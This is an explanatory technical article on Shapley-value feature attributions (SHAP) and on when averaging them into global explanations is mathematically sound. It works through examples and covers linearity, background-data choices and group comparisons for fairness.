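# Averaging Shapley attributions into global explanations of a model

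## Shapley values for a single prediction

A Shapley attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the input features. Each feature gets a positive or negative number for how much it moved the prediction away from the model's average output. The method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for sharing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to features instead of people.

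Analysts who use Shapley values seldom stop at one prediction. Software such as the SHAP package takes a set of instances (loan applicants, say, or patients) and returns a table of attributions with one row per instance and one column per feature. The analyst usually wants to draw a single statement about the model from that table, such as that it relies mostly on age or that a high income lowers its risk scores. Averaging each column is the obvious way to get one, but the average can't mean more than the individual attributions do, and each attribution has a rather particular meaning.

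### Sharing the value of a game

A coalition game consists of n players and a rule v that gives a value v(S) to every subset S of them, including the empty subset. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses a market for gloves as one of its examples. In the smallest interesting version, one player owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove sells for nothing. So v(S) is 1 if S contains the left glove and at least one right glove, and 0 otherwise. How should the three players split the dollar?

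Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and to credit each player with what they add on arrival. Write P for the set of players who arrive before player i. The Shapley value of i is then the average over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ over orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The owner of the left glove adds a dollar in the four of six orders where they don't arrive first, so their value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only in the order where they arrive second, right after the left glove's owner, so their value is 1/6. The three values add up to the dollar.

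What a player adds depends only on who is already there, and the sequence in which they came makes no difference. Exactly |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders put the members of S before player i and everyone else after, where |S| is the number of players in S. Grouping the orders this way gives the form that most papers on machine learning print:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over subsets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

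For the left glove there are four such subsets. The empty set and the set of both other players have weight 1/3 each, and the two single-player sets have weight 1/6 each. The left glove adds nothing to the empty set and a dollar to each of the other three, so the weighted total is again 2/3.

Why this rule and no other? Because it is the only one with a short list of properties that most people would ask of a fair division. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the list in the form that suits models, with features as the players:

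- The sum rule, also called efficiency: the Shapley values of all features add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them get the same value.
- The null-feature property: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if u and v are two games with the same features, and a and b are any two numbers, the Shapley values of the game a·u + b·v are a times those of u plus b times those of v.

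Linearity looks like the dullest of the four, and it does most of the work once an analyst starts averaging.

### Turning a model into a game

A coalition game needs a value for every subset of the features, but a model takes a complete row of inputs, and most models cannot run on a row with blanks in it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and they named the Shapley values of this game SHAP values. They credit three earlier methods with applying Shapley's formula to predictions. Their contribution was to show that several rival techniques were versions of one scheme, and that within this scheme only Shapley values satisfy a few properties close to the ones above.

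When every feature is known, v is the prediction f(x), and when none is known, it is the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. By the sum rule, the attributions in a row therefore add up to the prediction minus the base value. Analysts can check this on any table, but they have to use the right units. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, the SHAP package explains log-odds by default, so the rows add up in log-odds, not probabilities.

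When only some features are known, the result depends on how the analyst fills in the others. The replacement values come from background data, a set of instances that represents the model's usual inputs. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1000 randomly chosen rows. There are two common ways to draw replacement values from these rows.

Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, S. For each background row, the analyst replaces the features in S with their values from the instance being explained and runs the model, then averages the outputs over all rows. This average is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S are the known values and X_rest are the features taken from the background row. Taking all the unknown features from the same row preserves the relations among them and removes only their dependence on the known features.

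Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If the known feature is a height of two metres, the missing weight comes from people of about that height. (Many papers write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.)

When features depend on each other, interventional and conditional SHAP can disagree even about very simple models. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that returns its first input, f(x1, x2) = x1, on data where x1 and x2 are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The base value is 1/2. For the instance (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives the whole difference of 1/2 to x1 and nothing to x2. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each, even though the model never uses x2, because anyone who learns that x2 is 1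 also learns that the output will be 1. The null-feature property still holds, because it concerns the game, and x2 does change v in the conditional game. But a nonzero conditional SHAP value doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional SHAP is the correct version. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation and used independent draws as an approximation, so on this view the approximation is better than the original definition. Frye and colleagues disagree, because independent draws can produce impossible combinations of feature values. In census data, a known marital status of "never married" can be combined with a relationship of "husband" taken from another row, and the model was not trained on such combinations.

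Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the application, which seems right. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. Predicted risk fell far more when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the conditional one. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the change that a reset undoes. Their other experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and found that conditional SHAP ranked more of the true genes near the top, since it also gives credit to genes that the model left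 out in favour of correlated ones.

Analysts choose interventional SHAP when they want to know what the model computes, for instance to debug it or to tell an applicant what to change. They choose conditional SHAP when they want to know which features carry information about the output, including a protected attribute that the model picks up only through features correlated with it.

Interventional values are also more convenient to compute, because they need only the background rows, while conditional values need an estimate of how the features depend on each other (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). Very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, for example, so an analyst who averages over exact matches soon runs out of data and has to fit another model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature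 importance measures* (2020) criticizes the conditional version for this extra modelling and the interventional version for its unrealistic inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the definition of v(S) often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Analysts can easily make this choice by accident. If the analyst supplies background data, the SHAP package's explainer for tree models returns interventional values by default. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each one, which is a rough version of conditional SHAP. Two analysts with the same model and the same instances can therefore get different tables if only one of them supplies background data.

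### The four-case example

A model small enough to work by hand shows what the cells contain. Let x1 and x2 be two yes/no features, coded 1 and 0 and independent of each other, so that the four possible cases are equally likely. The model is

f = 10 + 4·x1 + 6·x1·x2

The last term is an interaction, so x2 adds 6 to the output if x1 is 1 and nothing if x1 is 0. The output is 10 for cases (0,0) and (0,1), 14 for (1,0) and 20 for (1,1). These four cases are also the background data, so the base value is (10 + 10 + 14 + 20)/4 = 13.5.

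Interventional and conditional SHAP coincide here, so one table serves for both. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the two coincide whenever the features are independent.

Take case (1,1), with its output of 20. The game has four values:

- With nothing known, v is the base value, 13.5.
- With only x1 = 1 known, the analyst overwrites x1 with 1 in all four background rows. The outputs become 14, 20, 14 and 20, and v is 17.
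- With only x2 = 1 known, the same procedure gives 10, 10, 20 and 20, and v is 15.
- With both known, v is the prediction, 20.

Two features can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output by 3.5 (from 13.5 to 17), and x2 then raises it by 3 (from 17 to 20). If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output by 1.5 (from 13.5 to 15), and x1 then raises it by 5 (from 15 to 20). Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (3.5 + 5)/2 = 4.25 for x1 and (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 for x2. They add up to 20 − 13.5 = 6.5, as the sum rule requires.

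The other three cases go the same way:

| Case (x1, x2) | Output | v with only x1 known | v with only x2 known | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum of attributions | Output − 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 20 | 17 | 15 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| (1,0) | 14 | 17 | 12 | 2.75 | −2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 10 | 10 | 15 | −4.25 | 0.75 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| (0,0) | 10 | 10 | 12 | −2.75 | −0.75 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

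A second way to calculate the same numbers shows how the interaction is divided. As Fumagalli and colleagues explain, a feature's Shapley value equals its own main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. The main effect is the feature's contribution when it is added first. For x1 this is 3.5 when x1 is 1 and −3.5 when it is 0, and for x2 it is 1.5 or −1.5. In case (1,1) the two main effects account for 5 of the 6.5, and the remaining 1.5 is the interaction. Half of it goes to each feature, which gives 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 and 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. The interaction is 1.5 whenever the two features are equal and −1.5 whenever they differ, so the rest of the table can be calculated the same way.

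In case (0,1), x2 gets an attribution of 0.75, even though switching it on or off leaves the output at 10 because x1 is 0. If x2 is revealed first, x1 is still unknown and might be 1, so learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 13.5 to 15. If x1 is revealed first, revealing x2 changes nothing. The average of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75. A SHAP value thus measures how a feature's value shifts the expected output as the analyst fills in the other features step by step. Readers of attribution tables easily confuse this with how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Cases (0,1) and (0,0) have the same output but different attributions for both features.

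## Why averaging Shapley values is sound

Suppose an analyst wants to describe what the four-case model does when x1 is 1. Two rows of the table qualify, with attributions of 4.25 and 2.75 for x1, and the mean is 3.5. This mean is also an attribution, because a mean of Shapley values is always the Shapley value of a game that the analyst can write down. Many other statistics lack this property. For example, the mean of two towns' median incomes is generally not the median income of the two towns together.

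### The proof of linearity

The proof needs only the subset formula for the Shapley value. With w(S) for the weight of each subset, it reads

φᵢ(v) = Σ over subsets S without i of w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weights w(S) depend on the number of features and the size of S. They don't depend on v. Each Shapley value is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the numbers v(S). With two features, the sum for x1 is

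φ₁(v) = ½·v(x1) − ½·v(nothing) + ½·v(x1 and x2) − ½·v(x2)

whatever the model and whatever the instance.

Now take two games u and v with the same features, and two numbers a and b. The combined game a·u + b·v has the value a·u(S) + b·v(S) for each subset S. Putting it into the formula gives

φᵢ(a·u + b·v) = Σ w(S) · [ a·u(S ∪ {i}) + b·v(S ∪ {i}) − a·u(S) − b·v(S) ]

= a · Σ w(S) · [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ] + b · Σ w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

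= a·φᵢ(u) + b·φᵢ(v)

and that is linearity. Repeating the step extends it to any number of games, which is how Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, state the property.

The proof works for any fixed weights, so it also applies to the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues, who give some feature orders more probability than others, for instance to reveal causes before their effects.

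### The averaged game

Take m instances and give them weights c₁, …, c_m that add up to 1. Equal weights produce the ordinary mean. Unequal weights are useful if, say, young applicants are rarer in the sample than in the population and the analyst wants to correct for that. Each instance k has its own game v_k, and the averaged game is the weighted mean of these games, subset by subset:

v̄(S) = c₁·v₁(S) + … + c_m·v_m(S)

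Linearity then gives

φᵢ(v̄) = c₁·φᵢ(v₁) + … + c_m·φᵢ(v_m)

The left-hand side is the Shapley value of feature i in the averaged game. The right-hand side is the signed average of feature i's attributions, a plain or weighted mean in which positive and negative values can cancel. The two sides are equal for any model and any set of instances, whether or not the features are correlated, and for both interventional and conditional SHAP.

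Because the averages are Shapley values, they obey the sum rule. With every feature known, the averaged game's value is the mean prediction for the set. With nothing known, it is the base value, which all the instances share. So the averages add up to the set's mean prediction minus the base value. (Over the whole background dataset, they add up to zero.)

Here are the games for the two cases with x1 = 1:

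| Game | Nothing known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case (1,1) | 13.5 | 17 | 15 | 20 |
| Case (1,0) | 13.5 | 17 | 12 | 14 |
| Averaged game | 13.5 | 17 | 13.5 | 17 |

Averaging the attributions gives (4.25 + 2.75)/2 = 3.5 for x1 and (2.25 − 2.25)/2 = 0 for x2. The averaged game gives the same values, because x1 adds 3.5 (from 13.5 to 17) whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing in either position. The total of 3.5 is the mean prediction of 17 minus the base value of 13.5.

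The argument also holds for weighted averages. If case (1,1) counts three times as much as case (1,0), the average Shapley values are 3.875 for x1 and 1.125 for x2. They add up to 5, the difference between the weighted mean prediction of 18.5 and the base value.

For interventional SHAP, the averaged game's value v̄(S) is the model's mean output when the features in S come from the explained sample and the other features come from the background data. A feature's signed average therefore measures how much the mean output changes when that feature switches from background values to the sample's values, averaged over the orders in which the features can switch. The signed average for x2 is zero because x2 = 1 in half of the cases with x1 = 1 and in half of the background data. Switching x2 therefore changes nothing on average, even though x2 moves both individual predictions by 2.25.

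The instances don't even have to share an output. Frye and colleagues define global Shapley values for a classifier by explaining, for each data point, the probability that the model gives to the point's true class. Base values differ between classes, and the averaged game averages these too. The global values then add up to the mean probability that the model gives to the true class, minus the mean probability that it would give to that class on the features of a randomly drawn data point. Frye and colleagues call the global values shares of the model's accuracy. This is the accuracy of drawing labels at random from the predicted probabilities, not the usual accuracy of choosing the most probable class.

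### Averages weighted by influence or distance

*Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) uses linearity to explain a single prediction through other instances. Its motivating example is a doctor who diagnoses a patient by remembering similar patients and what mattered in their cases. The paper's method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), estimates how much each training example influences the model's loss on the instance being explained, using a formula for how that loss would change if the example counted slightly more in training. AVA then computes attributions for the k most influential examples and averages them with weights proportional to influence. The paper justifies the averaging on the grounds that Shapley values can be added and scaled across games.

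They tested AVA on five datasets with four kinds of model. For each dataset they trained a small decision tree and counted how many of the tree's features an explanation recovered. AVA recovered more than plain SHAP in 17 of the 20 comparisons. On a diabetes dataset with a neural network, AVA recovered 50% of the features and plain SHAP recovered 40%. The paper describes AVA as matching or beating the plain method on every dataset, but its results include a drop from 95% to 85% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the Iris flower data. The test is also indirect, because the tree is a different model from the one that AVA explains, and the two may rely on different features.

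A later version, in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), replaces influential examples with nearest neighbours and weights each neighbour by the inverse of its distance. The paper proves, using the linearity step above, that the result is a Shapley value explanation. The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of a game in which each feature always adds its number, whatever else is known. The choice of game matters, and here it is the weighted combination of the neighbours' games, which doesn't include the game of the instance itself.

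The four-case example is too small to have sensible neighbours, but it shows the difference clearly. Suppose someone explains case (1,1) by averaging the attributions of the two cases that differ from it in one feature, (1,0) and (0,1). The average is −0.75 for each feature, and the two averages correctly add up to −1.5, which is those cases' mean output of 12 minus 13.5. But the attributions of case (1,1) itself are 4.25 and 2.25. The gap would be much smaller with close neighbours and a smooth model, but AVA attributions still don't have to add up to the prediction they are meant to explain.

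In return, AVA makes explanations more stable. Bhatt and colleagues measured the average distance between an instance's explanation and those of nearby instances with the same prediction. Compared with plain SHAP, AVA reduced this distance from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data, from 0.22 to 0.13 on the Iris data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. These results are roughly what one would expect, since an average over neighbours should vary less between nearby instances than the individual explanations do.

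### What SHAP values are linear in

People who call SHAP values linear can mean several things, and some of them are false. An analyst might want to combine games, models, sets of background data or the instances' feature values, and the attributions don't follow along in every case:

| Ingredient to combine | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Shapley values of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
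| Games | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Models | Linear | Linear | Not linear |
| Background data | Linear | Not linear | Not linear |
| Feature values | Not linear | Not linear | Not linear |

The row for games states the theorem, which has no exceptions. The results in the other rows depend on how the analyst builds the game from its ingredients.

SHAP values are linear in the model because v(S) is an expected output, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. Software can therefore explain each tree separately and average the results. The formula f = 10 + 4·x1 + 6·x1·x2 can likewise be explained term by term. In case (1,1), the constant adds nothing to either feature's SHAP value, the term 4·x1 adds 2 to x1's, and the term 6·x1·x2 adds 2.25 to each.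 The totals are 4.25 for x1 and 2.25 for x2, as before.

If the game measures a model's loss, meaning its error on an instance, an ensemble's attributions are not the average of its members' attributions, because a loss is generally not linear in the prediction. Suppose the true value is 1, and two models predict 0 and 2. Each has a squared error of 1, but the average of the two models predicts 1 and has no error. Loss attributions can still be averaged over instances, because this only involves adding games, and Covert and colleagues rely on this averaging.

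Interventional SHAP values are linear in the background data. Sarpong and Commey list a single-reference version of v(S), which takes the unknown features from one fixed row. Interventional v(S) is the mean of these single-reference values over the background rows. An explanation with 100 background rows is therefore the average of 100 explanations with one background row each. An analyst can likewise pool the results from two background sets by averaging them, weighted by the sets' sizes.

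With conditional SHAP, averaging the results from separate background datasets doesn't generally give the result for the pooled data. For example, two hospitals might each supply ten background patients, with a feature that records whether a patient has a fever. In the first hospital, one patient has a fever, and the model's output for that patient is 0. In the second, nine patients have a fever, and the output for each of them is 10. If the analyst knows only that a new patient has a fever, the conditional value of v is 0 with the first hospital's data and 10 with the second's, which averages to 5. But in the pooled data, ten patients have a fever, and their mean output is 9. Pooling gives the second hospital more weight because more of its patients have a fever.

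An easy mistake is to average a group's feature values instead of its attributions, and then explain the resulting "typical" instance. For cases (1,1) and (0,0), this instance is (0.5, 0.5), which isn't a possible input if the features are yes/no. The formula returns the base value of 13.5 for it, and both features get an attribution of zero. Averaging the two cases' attributions gives 0.75 for each feature, and these add up to the difference between the cases' mean output of 15 and the base value. Averaging the feature values loses the information that the two features are high together or low together.

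### Steps that break the guarantee

A weighted average of rows keeps the guarantee. Most other ways of summarizing a column lose it, sometimes without the analyst noticing.

The most common departure from plain averaging is to take absolute values first. For the two cases with x1 = 1, this changes the averages from 3.5 and 0 to 3.5 and 2.25. These add up to 5.75, which doesn't correspond to the mean prediction or any other value of the averaged game. Squaring has the same effect and also changes the units. An analyst may have good reasons to use either method, such as wanting to know that x2 matters in each case, but linearity doesn't justify them.

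Averaging ranks discards the sizes of the attributions. If one feature's attributions are 10 and 0 in two instances and another's are 1 and 1, each feature ranks first once and second once. Their average ranks are tied, although their average attributions are 5 and 1. Medians discard less information, but they generally break the sum rule because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

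The identity also requires the same weights for every feature. An analyst who averages each feature over only the instances where its attribution is positive would report 3.5 for x1 and 2.25 for x2. Each number is a Shapley value for some set of instances, but the sets are different, so the numbers belong to different games and their sum has no useful meaning.

In their 2020 experiments, Bhatt and colleagues scaled all attribution vectors to length 1 before combining them. Scaling a row multiplies all its attributions by the same number, so the result is still a weighted sum of games, but instances with small attributions get more weight than the analyst chose to give them. If an analyst divides each of the two rows with x1 = 1 by the total size of its attributions, the average for x2 goes from 0 to about −0.05, only because case (1,0) has smaller attributions than case (1,1).

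Finally, the output scale matters. Many classifiers produce log-odds, which a nonlinear function converts into probabilities. Suppose two applicants have log-odds of 0 and 4. Their mean is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the mean of their two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, is 0.74. Attributions averaged in log-odds add up to the mean log-odds minus the base value in log-odds. Converting that total into a probability doesn't give the group's mean probability, and there is no correct way to convert the individual attributions either. An analyst who wants to make statements about probabilities has to compute attributions for the probability itself before averaging. Changing units, such as from dollars to cents, does no harm because it multiplies everything by the same number.

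### The dispute over the additivity axiom

The argument above derives linearity from the Shapley formula. The usual argument for Shapley values instead derives the formula from linearity and the other axioms. Game theorists often state linearity for a plain sum of two games and call it additivity. If linearity is a bad axiom, is averaging still sound?

Game theorists have been uneasy about additivity since the 1950s. If the same people negotiate two business deals together, someone can make concessions in one to gain in the other, and the outcome may be quite different from that of two separate negotiations. It is therefore unclear why the value of the combined game should be the sum of the two values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* raises this doubt in machine learning. The paper quotes a textbook's judgement that additivity is "not nearly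 so innocent as the other two" axioms, and adds that the sum of two games doesn't mean very much.

For averages over instances, that last objection seems weak. Features don't negotiate, so combining two games has no strategic effect. The combined game is also meaningful, because it is the model's average output for a group of instances when only some of their features are known. People might care about that quantity even if they weren't using Shapley values.

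The paper's other argument is better. Without additivity, other rules become possible, including one that gives nothing to features that never add anything and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule satisfies the sum rule, symmetry and the null-feature property, but it is useless for a linear model because a feature with a huge effect gets the same as one with a tiny effect. The paper concedes that additivity rules it out. However, Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models. Take a model that multiplies its inputs, with independent features that average zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero. All the value therefore appears when the last feature becomes known, and each of the d features gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

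Equal shares are perhaps not absurd for a product, since every factor is needed. But averaging doesn't fix the problem, because if all the features are tied in every row, they are also tied in the average over any set of rows.

The equal-split rule also shows what linearity contributes. In case (1,1) it gives each feature half of 6.5, and in case (1,0) half of 0.5, so each feature's average is 1.75. In the averaged game, however, x2 adds nothing to any subset, so the rule gives 3.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. An analyst who used this rule would have two conflicting summaries of the same two cases and no obvious way to choose between them.

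Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, list five objections to Shapley values, none of which concerns the addition of games. The "additivity" they object to is the sum rule, because they see no reason why the importance of interacting features should add up to a total. They also complain that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats this complaint. A signed average of SHAP values is slightly easier to interpret than the error-based values they discuss, since it has the units of the model's output and is part of a known total. But it is still an average over many subsets of features, and Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care about all those subsets when most of them make for poor models. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) similarly argues that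 the sum rule and additivity turn the Shapley value into an average over models, which can be the wrong thing for someone who has to choose one set of features. This is a reason to doubt the individual rows for some purposes, but not to doubt that they can be averaged.

Shapley values can also be derived without assuming additivity. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young (1985) replaces it with monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and the sum rule. Linearity follows from these three axioms, and the null-player axiom isn't needed either. Monotonicity is also easier to defend than additivity for explanations. If one model relies on income at least as much as another does, whichever other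 features are known, then income should not get a lower attribution in the first model.

Symmetry is also needed to single out the Shapley value. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) presents the sum rule, monotonicity and the null-feature property as enough, with symmetry and linearity as further benefits. But a rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also has those three properties, and its attributions generally differ from Shapley values. In case (1,1), adding x1 first and x2 second gives 3.5 to x1 and 3 to x2.

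Another substitute is the balanced-contributions condition, which *Shapley values for feature selection* also discusses. For any two players, removing either one must change the other's share by the same amount. In case (1,1), x1 gets 4.25 with x2 in the game and 3.5 without it, while x2 gets 2.25 with x1 and 1.5 without it, so both differences are 0.75. Together with the sum rule, this condition also leads to the Shapley value, and it doesn't involve adding two games.

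Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with a requirement that no coalition can profit by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by lowering its worth. This requirement is sensible when the players are people who might cheat, but less relevant when they are features. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) keeps additivity but shows that the axioms determine a game's value even if they are applied only to that game's subgames and the games built from them by adding and subtracting. Someone could therefore accept additivity within each instance's game, have no opinion on adding the games of different instances, and still get Shapley's formula for every instance.

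The averaging identity then follows by algebra. It holds for anyone who computes the rows with the formula, including people who think additivity is a poor norm or who chose Shapley values only because their software offers them. It is not a reason to prefer Shapley values to other attribution rules, because it also holds for any rule with fixed weights, including the one that always adds x1 before x2.

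## Choosing which instances to average and what to compare them with

If SHAP values are computed for a whole dataset and the background data are that same dataset, each feature's average SHAP value is exactly zero, however much the model relies on the feature. The sum rule implies only that these averages add up to zero, but each is also zero on its own. The signed average over the whole dataset, which an analyst will probably try first, therefore doesn't measure importance.

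### Why the average over everyone is zero

Suppose the explained sample and the background data have the same distribution. The proofs use the averaged game, whose value v̄(S) for a feature set S is the mean of the single-instance values of S.

For conditional SHAP, v̄(S) is the average over all instances of the expected output given the known features:

v̄(S) = E[ E[f(X) | X_S] ] = E[f(X)]

The second step uses the law of iterated expectation, under which subgroup means, weighted by subgroup size, average to the overall mean. This holds for every S, so the averaged game is constant. No feature adds anything to any subset, so every Shapley value is zero.

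For interventional SHAP, v̄(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_rest)], where x is a draw from the explained sample and x′ is an independent draw from the background data. Since x and x′ have the same distribution, swapping them doesn't change the expectation. After the swap, the features in S come from the background and the others come from the sample, so v̄(S) equals v̄ of the features outside S.

For any order of adding the features, let P be the features before feature i and Q the features after it. In this order, i adds v̄(P ∪ {i}) − v̄(P). In the reverse order, it adds v̄(Q ∪ {i}) − v̄(Q). The features outside Q ∪ {i} are P, and those outside Q are P ∪ {i}, so the second difference equals v̄(P) − v̄(P ∪ {i}), the negative of the first. The contributions of i in each order and its reverse therefore cancel, and its Shapley value is zero.

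The interventional game doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. Suppose f = x1·x2 and the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Then v̄ is 1/2 if neither or both of the features come from the sample, and 1/4 if only one does. Feature x1 adds −1/4 when it comes first and 1/4 when it comes second, and these cancel in the ordinary Shapley value. An asymmetric Shapley value that always adds x1 first would instead average −1/4 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. For conditional SHAP, the averages are zero under any ordering.

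In both columns of the four-case table, every positive attribution has a negative one of the same size, so both columns average zero, even though x1 is clearly the more influential feature.

In real tables, the averages are seldom exactly zero, which makes the problem harder to notice. Analysts often explain a whole dataset against a random 100 of its rows. In a linear model, a feature's signed average is then its coefficient times the difference between the dataset's mean and the mean of those 100 rows. That difference is typically about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation and arises only from which rows were drawn, so ranking features by these averages is not meaningful. Compressing the background can also move the averages away from zero. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a background summarized by k-means clustering defines a different game, with different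 Shapley values.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines a global SHAP value as the signed mean over the same distribution that supplies the background. The paper proves that the interventional version can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and some tree ensembles. By the argument above, the interventional and conditional versions are both zero for every model, so no computation is needed. The results for baseline SHAP, which takes unknown features from one fixed row, don't have this problem.

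A signed average is informative only if the sample being explained differs from the background or the output being explained depends on each instance's label.

### One class against everyone

The simplest option is to explain only the members of one class, such as people who defaulted on a loan, and keep the whole dataset as background. The average attributions then add up to the class's mean prediction minus the mean prediction over the whole dataset. The averages in the previous section, 3.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, were computed this way, with the cases where x1 = 1 as the class.

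If there are only two classes, averaging attributions over the second class as well adds no information, so a chart with bars for both is redundant. Suppose 10% of applicants defaulted and income has an average attribution of 0.9 among them. Its average among everyone else must be −0.1, because its average over all applicants is zero.

For interventional SHAP, including the class itself in the background changes only the scale of the class's average values. Interventional SHAP values are linear in the background data, a property that *The Explanation Game* (2019) also relies on. The averages against everyone are therefore a weighted mean of the averages against the class itself, which are zero, and the averages against the rest. If the class makes up a share p of the data, the averages against everyone are (1 − p) times the averages against the rest. In the four-case example, comparing the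 cases where x1 = 1 with those where x1 = 0 gives 7 and 0, twice the earlier 3.5 and 0.

Changing the background can change the ranking of features as well as the scale of their attributions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that analysts should choose the background to fit the contrastive question they want to answer. An analyst who asks why defaulters at one branch score higher than those at another needs the second branch's defaulters as the background, because using the general population would instead explain why the first branch's defaulters score differently from the population.

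### One group against another

To compare two groups, an analyst can average the attributions separately in each group, using the same background, and subtract. The base value cancels, so the differences add up to the gap between the groups' mean predictions. People who study fairness call this gap the demographic parity difference. (Demographic parity itself means that the predictions don't depend on group membership at all.)

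SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* compares attributions between women and men in a simulated set of 10,000 loan applicants, about half of them women. True default risk doesn't depend on sex, so any gap comes from errors deliberately added to the simulation. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the difference appears in the attributions of reported income. In another scenario, the simulation under-reports both women's job histories and women's defaults. These errors offset each other, so the groups' mean predictions show no measurable gap. The per-feature differences still reveal both errors, one in job history and the other in a shopping score that happens to correlate with sex.

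The differences don't show why a feature contributes to a gap. The differences for reported income would be the same whether women really earned less or their income was misreported. They also don't separate errors in a feature from errors in the training labels, though adding sex to the model's inputs may partly help. In the simulation, this moved the shopping score's share of the gap to sex but left job history's share unchanged, which suggests that the shopping score had only been a proxy for a bias in the labels.

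In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) get the gap from a single averaged game. They divide each person's prediction by their group's share of the population and negate the result for one of the two groups. The mean over everyone is the gap, and the base value is zero. By linearity, the resulting Shapley values equal the differences between the groups' average Shapley values, provided the background and the output scale are the same. They also adapt the method to other fairness criteria, such as requiring equal predictions among people with the same true outcome.

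#### Shared background or direct comparison

There is another way to divide a gap among the features: explain group A with group B as the background. The attributions again add up to the gap, but the shares can be different. Take f = x1·x2, with A = (1,1), B = (0,0), and a population that contains A, B and a third case, (1,0), in equal numbers. Interventional SHAP gives

| Comparison | x1 | x2 | Total |
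|---|---|---|---|
| A against the population | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B against the population | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Difference between A and B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A directly against B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The gap in output is 1 with or without the third case in the background. In the direct comparison, the output changes only if both features change, so they share the credit equally. The third case already has x1 = 1 and lacks only x2, so including it makes x2 look more important, even though the question was not about that case.

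SHAP's simulation couldn't have shown this disagreement, because each tree in its model has only one split, so the model has no interactions. Without interactions, a feature's share of the gap is the difference between the two groups' means of that feature's term, which doesn't depend on the background.

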